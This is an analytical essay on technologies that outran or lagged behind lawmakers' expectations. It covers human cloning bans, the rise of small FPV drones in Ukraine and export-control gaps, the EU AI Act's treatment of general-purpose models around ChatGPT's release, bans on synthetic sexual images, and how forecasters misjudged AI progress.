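Cloning a person means creating a baby with the same nuclear genes as someone already born. This began to look realistic in February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep.

Governments reacted quickly. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks of the news. In November 1997 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration against reproductive cloning. The Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998, and it came into force in 2001, the year Britain passed its own ban. France and Germany also proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001. But governments disagreed about whether it should cover cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

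A few people claimed that cloned babies were imminent. In early 1998, Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced plans for a cloning clinic. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, said in November 2002 that a woman would give birth to a clone the following January. The next month, Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, said that the first cloned baby had already been born. None of them produced proof, and there is still no verified case of a cloned human.

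Bans on human cloning probably discouraged serious laboratories, so the absence of cloned babies doesn't show that lawmakers' fears were groundless. But bans can't be the whole explanation, because many countries had none and the US Congress never passed a federal one. Cloning also rarely worked. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by a similar method, after transferring 79 embryos to get two surviving infants. Few doctors would take such risks with human pregnancies, particularly when infertile couples had safer options.

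### The missing cases

Accounts of technology outrunning law rarely discuss human cloning, because laws on it were passed before the technology existed, and it never arrived. They also rarely cover technologies that stalled, such as hydrogen and carbon capture, which have fallen short of forecasts. These accounts usually start from a law that no longer works, and a technology that nobody uses causes no accidents or lawsuits for them to describe.

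This way of choosing cases can greatly inflate the apparent frequency of early arrival. Suppose experts discuss 100 new technologies, of which 35 reach wide use, and 7 of those 35 arrive early. An author who collects only the cases in which technology surprised lawmakers will find that all of them arrived early. The share is 20% among technologies that reached wide use and 7% among all those discussed. A regulator who has just heard of a new technology needs the 7% figure, because nobody knows yet whether the technology will reach wide use.

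Memory adds to the problem. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. About four in five listeners wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous, apparently because they judged frequency by how easily examples came to mind. Mullany suspected something similar with the hype cycle. Gerard quotes his conclusion that the typical technology doesn't follow the curve, and that people believe it does because their recollection is biased.

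Driverless cars and human cloning are memorable cases too. Gartner's lists are better evidence because they include technologies that almost everyone has forgotten. But they include only technologies that attracted business attention, and they can omit an invention that spreads before it is hyped.

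## How did small drones become the main cause of casualties in Ukraine?

Before 2022, most of the excitement about military drones was about models as big as a light aircraft. The best-known argument that the excitement was overdone was also about these large drones. Small drones built from hobby parts received much less attention, but by 2025 they were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine.

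### What analysts expected

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tested three common beliefs: that drones slip past air defences and so favour the attacker, that they let weak forces match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. It examined the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used drones heavily against Armenia. None of these wars supported the beliefs. The drones were vulnerable to jamming and air defences, and they depended on expensive supporting equipment and skilled crews. The article, published in spring 2022, called the supposed revolution "at least premature and possibly exaggerated" and advised governments to be cautious about radical changes to their armed forces.

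A footnote limits the study to drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, while a consumer camera drone weighs about one kilogram. The title doesn't mention this limit, so a busy official could easily have thought the conclusion applied to small drones too.

The conclusion held up well for large drones. Ukraine's Turkish-built Bayraktar TB2s became famous in the first weeks of the invasion. But Russian missile crews quickly shot most of these drones down once Russia gave the crews more freedom to fire, according to *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (Pettyjohn, 2024). Each TB2 cost about $2 million, so Ukraine could not easily replace them.

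Some writers had expected cheap drones to matter more. T. X. Hammes, whom Calcara and colleagues cite, argued in 2016 that small, smart and cheap weapons would force states to move away from expensive ones. He was right about the direction of change, but few armies acted on his advice.

Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, did consider small drones in a March 2024 article presenting a report she had published the month before. She called FPV drones "an unexpected development" and agreed that they had made the front line far deadlier. But she judged the change evolutionary, because a revolution in warfare would have to make armies many times more effective and older weapons obsolete. She also thought even large numbers of small drones could not replace howitzers. An artillery shell contains about eight times as much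 explosive as an FPV drone, guns can fire many shells at once, and each drone needs a skilled pilot and a radio link that the enemy can jam.

Within about a year, drones had overtaken artillery as the main cause of casualties. This is consistent with Pettyjohn's comparison of firepower, since a weapon can be less powerful per shot and still hit more people. But it shows how quickly an accurate description of the battlefield went out of date. Her article can't be scored as a forecast, because it was mostly about what drones could do "currently" and gave no date by which that might change.

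### From camera drones to weapons

Drones had been used in the war since 2014, first for observation and by 2015 to drop explosives, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish think tank OSW. Their numbers grew enormously after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. One day into the invasion, Ukraine's defence ministry used Facebook to ask citizens for their hobby drones, according to Chávez's *Learning on the Fly* (2023). By July the appeal had become an international fundraising campaign.

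Most of these early drones were quadcopters, which have four rotors and can hover. The best known was the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI. Soldiers sometimes dropped grenades from them, but mainly used them to find targets for artillery. *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones depends on...* (Kunertova, 2023) reports that small drones cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from about 30 minutes to between three and five. It also notes that drones were already guiding artillery in the 1960s, though on a much smaller scale.

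Russia had better military drones but was slow to adopt civilian ones. Its soldiers bought quadcopters with their own money. Chávez found that in the summer of 2022 field commanders, rather than generals, pushed the army to change. The head of a Russian organisation that supplied drones to the troops admitted that no modern army, including Russia's, had been prepared for what he called "the Mavic phenomenon".

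Ukraine then turned to FPV drones because it was short of shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The report dates their appearance to 2023, although they were first used in battle in late 2022. Ukrainians adapted them from racing drones for about $400 each, according to Pettyjohn. Russia quickly copied them, and by early 2024 it was making more than Ukraine.

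Ukraine's production of small drones then grew faster than that of almost any other weapon in recent decades. The figures below come from different sources and don't all measure the same thing.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | Output of seven companies |
| 2023 | About 0.8 million | A rough estimate |
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | All types |
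| 2025 | At least 4 million | All types; OSW expected more than 4.5 million |
| 2026 | About 10 million | All types; a yearly rate that President Zelensky gave in July |

The 2022 figure comes from Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a 2026 study for the Australian Army. She also gives 4.5 million for 2025 but counts them all as FPV drones, whereas OSW expected only a little over 2 million to be FPVs. OSW is probably closer, because Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces used a little more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.5 million in total.

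Zelensky says Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and aims to reach 20 million with foreign support, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). In October, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported that the state procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026, in Ukrainian). RBC-Ukraine also cites Ukraine's general staff as saying that Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPVs this year.

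The best dated expectations are official targets. In late 2023 Zelensky announced a plan to make about a million drones the following year. Sceptics thought this unrealistic, but Ukraine made more than twice as many. The target for 2026 was 7 million, and by July Ukraine was producing at a higher rate. By the first section's test, mass production came early. But beating an official target is weaker evidence than beating a neutral forecast, because governments often choose targets they expect to beat. Wartime output figures are also hard to check.

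Some Ukrainian commanders also underestimated drones. OSW reports that in summer 2024 the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, blocked an initiative by the head of Ukraine's new drone forces. Ukraine launched a version of it, the "Drone Line", in February 2025.

### How many casualties do drones cause?

Most estimates of drones' share of casualties in 2025 and 2026 lie between 60% and 80%. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, gives the most detailed recent figures. Ukraine's general staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in September 2026, and the defence ministry attributed 32,739 of these casualties, about 71%, to drones. Rushton's newspaper, the Kyiv Independent, put the share for both armies at around 80% in another article from mid-2026.

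| Where the estimate appears | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, citing a French institute | Up to 80% in 2025 | Casualties in the war |
| OSW, citing The New York Times | 70–80% in 2025 | Russian killed and wounded |
| National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine | 60% in January 2026 | Russian losses, from FPV drones alone |
| Kyiv Independent | Around 80% in mid-2026 | All battlefield casualties, from small drones |
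| Rushton, from two official counts | 71% in September 2026 | Russian killed and severely wounded |

Some of these estimates differ because they cover different weapons. If FPV drones cause 60% of Russian losses, drones of all kinds could well cause 70% or 80%. Jack Watling, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, estimated that drones accounted for two thirds of the Russian tanks, vehicles and other hardware destroyed in one year. Readers sometimes confuse this figure with drones' share of casualties.

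Ukrainian officials supply much of the data, and they have an interest in large numbers. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from the defence ministry's own news agency, explains that units record each strike on video and that Brave1, a state innovation body, verifies it. This is better evidence than armies usually have, but it may overstate drones' share of casualties, because a drone carries a camera and a shell doesn't. Units also earn points for verified hits, so they have a reason to record as many as they can.

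Even if a quarter of September's drone casualties were false or belonged to other weapons, and the total stayed the same, drones would still be the main cause, at 53%. But most of the detailed figures cover only Russian casualties, and much less is public about what kills and wounds Ukrainians.

The count also leaves out the role drones play in finding targets for other weapons. If a drone finds a group of soldiers and an artillery crew fires at them, the casualties are attributed to artillery. Molloy reports that drones provide 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, so they contribute to many casualties that other weapons cause.

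### Why they spread so fast

Consumer purchases had already paid for the development of most of the technology, so Ukraine did not have to develop it. Chávez dates the start of mass production of civilian drones to around 2012. Ten years later, anyone could order a reliable flying camera online. In 2024 Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 drones weighing up to 7 kilograms from China, 98% of its imports in that class. For drones above 25 kilograms, the Chinese share was only 9.5%. Ukrainian factories also depended on China for many of their motors, batteries and electronic parts.

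Small companies could enter the business because an FPV drone can be built without a large factory. OSW counts 41 new aircraft companies in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and drones account for nearly all of the growth. Some volunteers assembled drones in home workshops and paid for them with public donations, because the state was providing too few. Scattered production is hard to destroy with missiles, and it allows a workshop to build what a particular unit needs. But the quality is uneven, and by 2025 Ukraine's drone forces were using more than 250 models.

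Drones improve faster because soldiers talk directly to manufacturers. A pilot who finds that a model no longer works against Russian jammers can tell its maker the same day. Molloy found that both sides now adapt in weeks rather than months or years. Ukraine has also built this feedback into its purchasing: units earn points for hits and can exchange them for drones and other equipment on an internal marketplace, so successful units get more supplies and the designs they prefer get more orders.

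From December 2024, the government required suppliers to certify that their drones met technical standards. The rule was meant to improve quality, but OSW reports that it initially lengthened procurement and created opportunities for corruption while front-line units were waiting for replacements. In June 2025 the defence ministry opened a platform on which brigades in the most important sectors could order FPV drones directly from approved suppliers.

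Demand for drones was high because Ukraine had too few shells and soldiers, and drones partly made up for both shortages. According to OSW, a brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month in 2025 but needed about 2,500. That year's state budget set aside about $18.5 billion for domestically made drones, and parliament later added about $5 billion. A peacetime army would have struggled to justify spending that much on a weapon with such a short record.

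### Jamming and the answers to it

People who doubted small drones most often cited jamming, and they had good evidence. In 2023 Forces News, a British military news service, reported a RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. OSW cites estimates that jammers stopped up to 75% of the drones both sides used in 2024. Even in 2025, between 60% and 80% of FPV strikes failed to destroy their targets.

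An inspector who tested one drone would therefore have found it unreliable, but an army that can send several cheap drones after each target cares less about reliability than about cost and supply. If Ukraine makes about 8.5 million FPV drones in 2026 and its drones keep causing casualties at the same rate, it will make more than 20 FPVs for every Russian soldier its drones kill or severely wound. Technology readiness levels are a poor guide to a weapon that is cheap and plentiful enough to lose in such numbers.

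Engineers also found ways around jamming, such as controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, so that there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had early models in 2023 but dropped them to concentrate on software that could steer a drone through the last part of its flight. Russia introduced its own fibre-optic drones in summer 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped it push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine, which had led the development of FPV drones, received its first deliveries of the fibre-optic type only in April 2025.

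Bad weather still limits drones. When Russia attacked under fog on 13 November 2026, Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 Russian troops, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

### Why export controls missed them

Governments already had rules on exporting unmanned aircraft. The most important are those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that the G7 countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia, Ukraine and Turkey, but not China or Iran.

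The MTCR divides exports into two categories. Members have agreed to refuse nearly all sales of Category I systems, which include rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The 500-kilogram threshold is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Category II includes aircraft that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load, and members decide on those case by case.

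These limits suit a cruise missile or a large military drone. An FPV drone carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive, less than a three-hundredth of the Category I payload. According to Rushton, small drones now make movement dangerous up to about 20 kilometres from the front, a fifteenth of the range limit. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities carry about 50 kilograms for up to 2,000 kilometres, which is far enough for Category II, but Iran is not a member.

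The debate about updating the rules also mostly concerned large aircraft. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat slower drones as Category II even if they exceeded both Category I limits. The change made it easier for American companies to sell drones like the Reaper but did not affect quadcopters.

Another agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers civilian goods with military uses. It controls drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with strong gusts. A typical FPV drone's battery lasts well under half an hour.

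Lower limits would have caught more drones, but they would have been very hard to enforce. Kunertova notes that customs officers can check whether goods match their paperwork but not who will eventually use them. A motor for a racing drone looks the same whatever its buyer intends. Traders can also send goods through other countries. OSW says most of Ukraine's imported drones arrive this way, and drone exports from Poland to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. China announced in 2023 that it would ban exports of civilian drones for military use, yet the 600,000 light drones from China reached Ukraine in 2024.

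Many of the governments that could have tightened the rules wanted Ukraine to have these drones, so they had little reason to restrict them. Outdated limits are therefore not the only reason the drones spread. The MTCR's limits are still good evidence of what its founders expected. They were worried about states with missile programmes, and did not plan for a weapon that volunteers could put together from parts bought online. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for years, would not cover most of these drones either, because people still steer them.

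### Other wars

Small drones became weapons elsewhere before they did in Ukraine. The Islamic State used them, as did insurgents in Myanmar and drug cartels, and Chávez predicted in early 2023 that such groups would learn from Ukraine. Ukraine was the first war in which two large armies used them, and they did so on a larger scale than anyone had before.

Armed drones of all sizes have since spread widely. Molloy writes that three countries had them in 2010, more than 40 by 2024, and 118 by 2026. The last two figures may use different definitions, because the jump is so large for about two years. She also reports that drones have featured in 70% of recent armed conflicts.

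Doctors in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, are now treating drone injuries too. *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* (2026) reports that bombs buried in roads mostly injure the legs and pelvis, while drones attack from above or from the side and cause more wounds to the head, neck and arms. Armed groups there have far less money than Ukraine or Russia, so their use of drones is a better sign than theirs of how accessible the technology has become. No counts of drone casualties in these wars are as detailed as Ukraine's. It would be a mistake to assume that drones cause 70% of casualties elsewhere, because the front in Ukraine is more than 1,200 kilometres long and moves slowly, which suits short-range weapons unusually well.

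### Did drones change the war or only its tactics?

Sceptics can accept all these figures and still argue that drones have not been decisive, because the war is in its fifth year and neither side has won. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia suffered its highest monthly losses of the war in October 2026 and kept attacking while its diplomats negotiated in Abu Dhabi. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that drones are "not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems". OSW describes a technological revolution in Ukraine's drone industry but expects drones to remain a complement to conventional weapons.

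Tactics, however, have changed greatly. Russian assault groups once had 30 to 50 soldiers, according to Firsov, and now have two to four. Tanks have become rare near the front because much cheaper drones can find and destroy them. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that Russian drone strikes along Ukrainian supply routes were enabling rapid advances near Pokrovsk, after months of slow fighting. Along with the Russian success in Kursk, this suggests that a temporary lead in drones can enable an army to take territory, although it has not won the war.

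Small drones cause so many casualties partly because both sides have them. A weapon that either army can copy within months will raise casualties on both sides without giving either a lasting advantage. Machine guns had a similar effect on the Western Front in the First World War, where they caused very heavy losses among attackers for years without settling the outcome. Calcara and colleagues doubted that drones would favour the attacker, and they were right about small drones as well as large aircraft, since small drones have mostly helped defenders. They were also right that close combat would continue. They were less accurate in doubting that drones would help weaker forces, because Ukraine used cheap drones to offset much of Russia's advantage in artillery and armour.

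Whether this is a revolution depends largely on the definition. Pettyjohn calls a change a revolution only if new weapons make old ones obsolete, and artillery is clearly not obsolete. The question matters less to a government deciding when to regulate small drones or protect its own airports and soldiers from them. Both armies already depended on FPV drones in 2023, while analysts were still debating how much drones mattered.

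## How did generative models reach mass use before lawmakers had planned for them?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By then, the European Union had spent 19 months on its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. Drafts of the act show that officials were discussing general-purpose systems at least a year before ChatGPT's release, and that they first responded by exempting them. The drafts therefore support only part of the usual account, in which the drafters had planned for software with a single job and ChatGPT took them by surprise.

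### A law organised by use

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their intended uses. It would ban a few uses, such as the scoring of citizens' behaviour by public authorities, and would place most of the duties on a longer list of high-risk uses. The vast majority of systems would face no new duties, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the European Parliament's official summary of the proposal.

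A system's category depended mainly on its "intended purpose". The term legally means "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", and the idea comes from product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. This approach works well for a lift or a toy, because the manufacturer knows what the product is for and can test it for that.

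The Commission's proposal put recruitment on its high-risk list, so a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to check its training data, document the system, provide for human oversight and assess its own compliance before the first sale. But a language model that can rank applicants, translate recipes and write poems has no single purpose to look up on the list, and the proposal had no separate rules for such a model. The subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares the later attempt to add such rules to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

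### What the drafters saw before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposals become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. On 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release, the Council's presidency circulated a revised draft, the *Presidency compromise text* (Council of the European Union, 2021), with a new article on "general purpose AI systems". Its examples included question answering, translation, and audio and video generation. The article treated such systems as having no intended purpose, and releasing one triggered no duties.

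The duties fell instead on whoever gave the system a purpose. An employer that used a general language model to rank applicants would legally become the provider of a high-risk system. The model's developer only had to cooperate "as appropriate".

This arrangement is defensible because a developer can't test a model for every job that customers might give it, while the employer knows how it will use the rankings. But the employer can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it would be responsible for faults that only the developer could fix.

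Critics made this objection well before ChatGPT. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default and pointed to language models such as GPT-3 and Gopher. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes its warning that such software can reach new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts". The institute also wanted developers to share responsibility with the European companies that used their systems. The Mozilla Foundation called the question "hotly debated" in an undated article, probably from 2022, since it describes GPT-3, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion as names readers had begun to hear in recent months.

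The Council was also changing its position. In May 2022 France, which then held the presidency, proposed giving developers of general-purpose systems some duties of their own. Ministers adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, but officials had finished the text in November.

General-purpose language models were also in commercial use before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. In March 2021, OpenAI announced that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which counts as deployment under the first section's definition. The drafters then had a year and a half to notice this before ChatGPT was released.

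The drafters misjudged how people would use these models. The 2021 exemption makes most sense if general-purpose systems are components that other companies buy and turn into products with specific purposes. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT directly to the public, and each user decided what to use it for.

The drafters also anticipated synthetic images better than synthetic text. The 2021 draft required people to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video, but the recital explaining this duty does not mention text. The Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text as well.

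### An official estimate of readiness

The Commission's research service had rated this technology shortly before the proposal. In *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) applied technology readiness levels (TRLs) to a dozen AI technologies. They argued that an AI technology has no single TRL, because a narrow version can be finished while a broader one is still a research project. So they rated each technology at several levels of generality, and a panel of specialists reviewed the results.

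| Type of virtual assistant | TRL in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Answers predetermined written questions in one field | 9 |
| Answers spoken questions in many fields | 7 to 9 |
| Converses on any topic, learns the user's routines and anticipates requests | 1 to 3 |

The second type covers products such as Siri and Alexa. The third would hold professional conversations on any topic and understand irony and emotion. About two years later, ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, though at first only in writing and without learning its users' habits. It met only part of the description, but it had 100 million weekly users within a year.

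The ratings can't be scored as a forecast, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did not say when the third type would be ready. They noted that its rating might be "changing rapidly" because of heavy investment, and thought that general assistants could transform society. They also admitted that people in their field were "terribly bad" at predicting new products, even in the short term.

They did, however, suggest a rule for judging which technologies would advance. If readiness declines only gradually as a system becomes more general, further progress looks promising. If it drops steeply, further progress may be far off, because the next step probably needs a new discovery. Readiness declined gradually for self-driving cars but dropped from 7–9 to 1–3 for virtual assistants.

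By this rule, general-purpose driving looked closer than general-purpose conversation, but chatbots now have more than a billion users while robotaxis still provide only a small share of rides. The rule may be right that a steep drop requires a discovery, but it doesn't predict how long the discovery will take or how quickly a product can follow. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had an example of a product that followed quickly in BERT, a language model that Google began using in its search engine less than a year after its researchers had published it.

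The study also treated machine translation, expert systems and virtual assistants as separate technologies, just as the Act assigned each purpose to a separate system. This was a fair description of most AI products in 2020. A single language model can now translate, give advice and hold a conversation, so neither classification has an obvious place for it.

### How ChatGPT grew so fast

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, less than a year after releasing ChatGPT. The number had passed 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), so it doubled about every eight months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. That total may include people who use only the company's other products, so the increase since October 2025 is less certain.

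These figures are worldwide, so they don't show when ChatGPT reached mass use in Europe, but they can usefully be compared with the pace of lawmaking. The Council's 2021 draft would have had the Commission review the list of high-risk uses every 24 months, and ChatGPT reached its first 100 million weekly users in half that time. A review could only have added new uses to the list, so it could not have brought in a model that had no particular use.

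OpenAI could release ChatGPT quickly because it had already finished training the underlying model, one of the GPT-3.5 series, in early 2022. Its engineers then trained that model further to hold a conversation, which took far less computing power than building a new one.

ChatGPT's chat window made the model usable by people who couldn't program. Until then, most GPT-3 users reached it through software that a developer had built on it or a test page meant for developers. In ChatGPT, users could type a question in ordinary language and get an answer for free.

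Delivery over the web avoided most of the delays that physical products such as drones and robotaxis face, because OpenAI's users already owned the phones and computers they needed. OpenAI did need more computing power as its audience grew, and in early 2023 its site was sometimes too full to accept more visitors.

Finally, OpenAI did not need official approval to release a chatbot. A new medicine or airliner has to pass a review before the public can use it, but neither the EU nor the United States required one for chatbots.

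Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3 helps show which of these reasons mattered most. OpenAI also delivered GPT-3, an existing model, over the internet without a licence. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, at first only to people on a waiting list, but it never came close to ChatGPT's audience. The most likely causes of the sudden growth are therefore the free chat window and the extra training that made the answers more useful. A regulator tracking only the models' underlying capability would have seen a fairly modest change between early and late 2022.

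Some existing law applied from the start. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority could act within four months of ChatGPT's release because it used a general privacy law in effect since 2018. That law did not cover most other risks that worried legislators, such as dangerous errors or misuse.

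### From ChatGPT to rules in force

ChatGPT's success turned a technical dispute into one of the main issues in the negotiations. In April 2023 a group of AI experts published a brief, with more than 50 signatories, against exempting general-purpose systems. Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* reports that they also warned lawmakers not to write rules only for chatbots. They recommended the definition in the Council's December 2022 text as a model, although officials had written it before ChatGPT existed.

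| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Council draft | Exempt |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Adapted high-risk duties, once the Commission had specified them |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for developers of all "foundation models" |
| August 2024 | Act in force | Duties for developers of all general-purpose models, to apply a year later |

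Parliament wanted developers to assess and reduce foreseeable risks before releasing a model, whatever its eventual use. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the law should regulate uses rather than the technology, which was the principle behind the 2021 proposal. Because some governments still defended that principle a year after ChatGPT's release, a lack of foresight can't fully explain the gap in the first draft.

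Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Parliament approved the final Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved it on 21 May (European Parliament and Council, 2024). The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computing power, its developer must also test it for serious dangers and report incidents.

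These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated that October. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The governance lag is therefore between two and a half and nearly five years counted from ChatGPT's release, depending on which date counts as "fitting rules in force". It is more than a year longer counted from the first commercial applications of GPT-3.

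Lawmakers have since postponed other parts of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws will start on 2 August 2028. According to the law firm COBALT, the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It did not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose models.

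The delay happened mainly because companies did not yet have technical standards to follow. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time without fixing this.

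The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission left out of its 2021 proposal, are in force, while the high-risk rules at the centre of that proposal are not. Lawmakers had planned for high-risk uses from the beginning, yet those rules will start more than six and a half years after they were first published. Poor foresight can't explain this delay, so ChatGPT is not the only reason the Act has been slow.

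ChatGPT is an early arrival by the first section's test, but the evidence is weak. The Act's drafters never said when they expected the public to use general-purpose models, and the AI Watch ratings have no dates attached, so the drafters' expectation has to be inferred from the 2021 exemption, which suited a market of business customers. Mass public use began before any version of the Act was in force.

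### Synthetic sexual images

The law has been slower still to deal with fake sexual images of real people. They became widely known in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude let anyone produce a fake nude from an ordinary photograph of a woman. Its developer withdrew it within days, but copies and imitations continued to circulate.

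Some legislators responded quickly. Virginia extended its law on sharing sexual images without consent to cover fakes from July 2019. An EU directive adopted in May 2024 requires member states to criminalise sharing such images by June 2027. A US federal law passed in May 2025 made publishing them a crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process.

The EU banned the AI systems themselves through the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus, which cites their "widespread use" since the Act's adoption. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, nine years after the Reddit videos. The gap in protection was smaller than those nine years suggest, because victims could sometimes rely on privacy or criminal law.

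Governance lagged for a long time here, but the technology did not arrive earlier than lawmakers expected. The Act's drafters knew about synthetic images of real people in 2021, but chose to require labels. A label may stop a fake speech from misleading voters. It does much less for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her, because the image can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

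The new ban also looks beyond a system's intended purpose. It covers systems that a provider designs to make such images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produce them. A company whose image generator readily undresses people in photographs can no longer avoid responsibility by saying it built the system for something else.

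## How far have forecasters misjudged AI since 2022?

The drafters of the EU's AI Act never wrote down when they expected the public to start using chatbots. Since 2022, researchers have collected many dated forecasts about AI, and some can now be checked against what happened. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

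### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to what AI achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

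| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

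An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a single result of this kind proves little. Four such results look much worse, but they aren't independent, because the same advances in language models improved all of them. It is probably fairer to count them as one large surprise. Even then, a forecaster with the superforecasters' odds could have given at most a 2.3% chance to all four happening, since all four together can't be more likely than the least likely one.

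The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

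Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on all these questions, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

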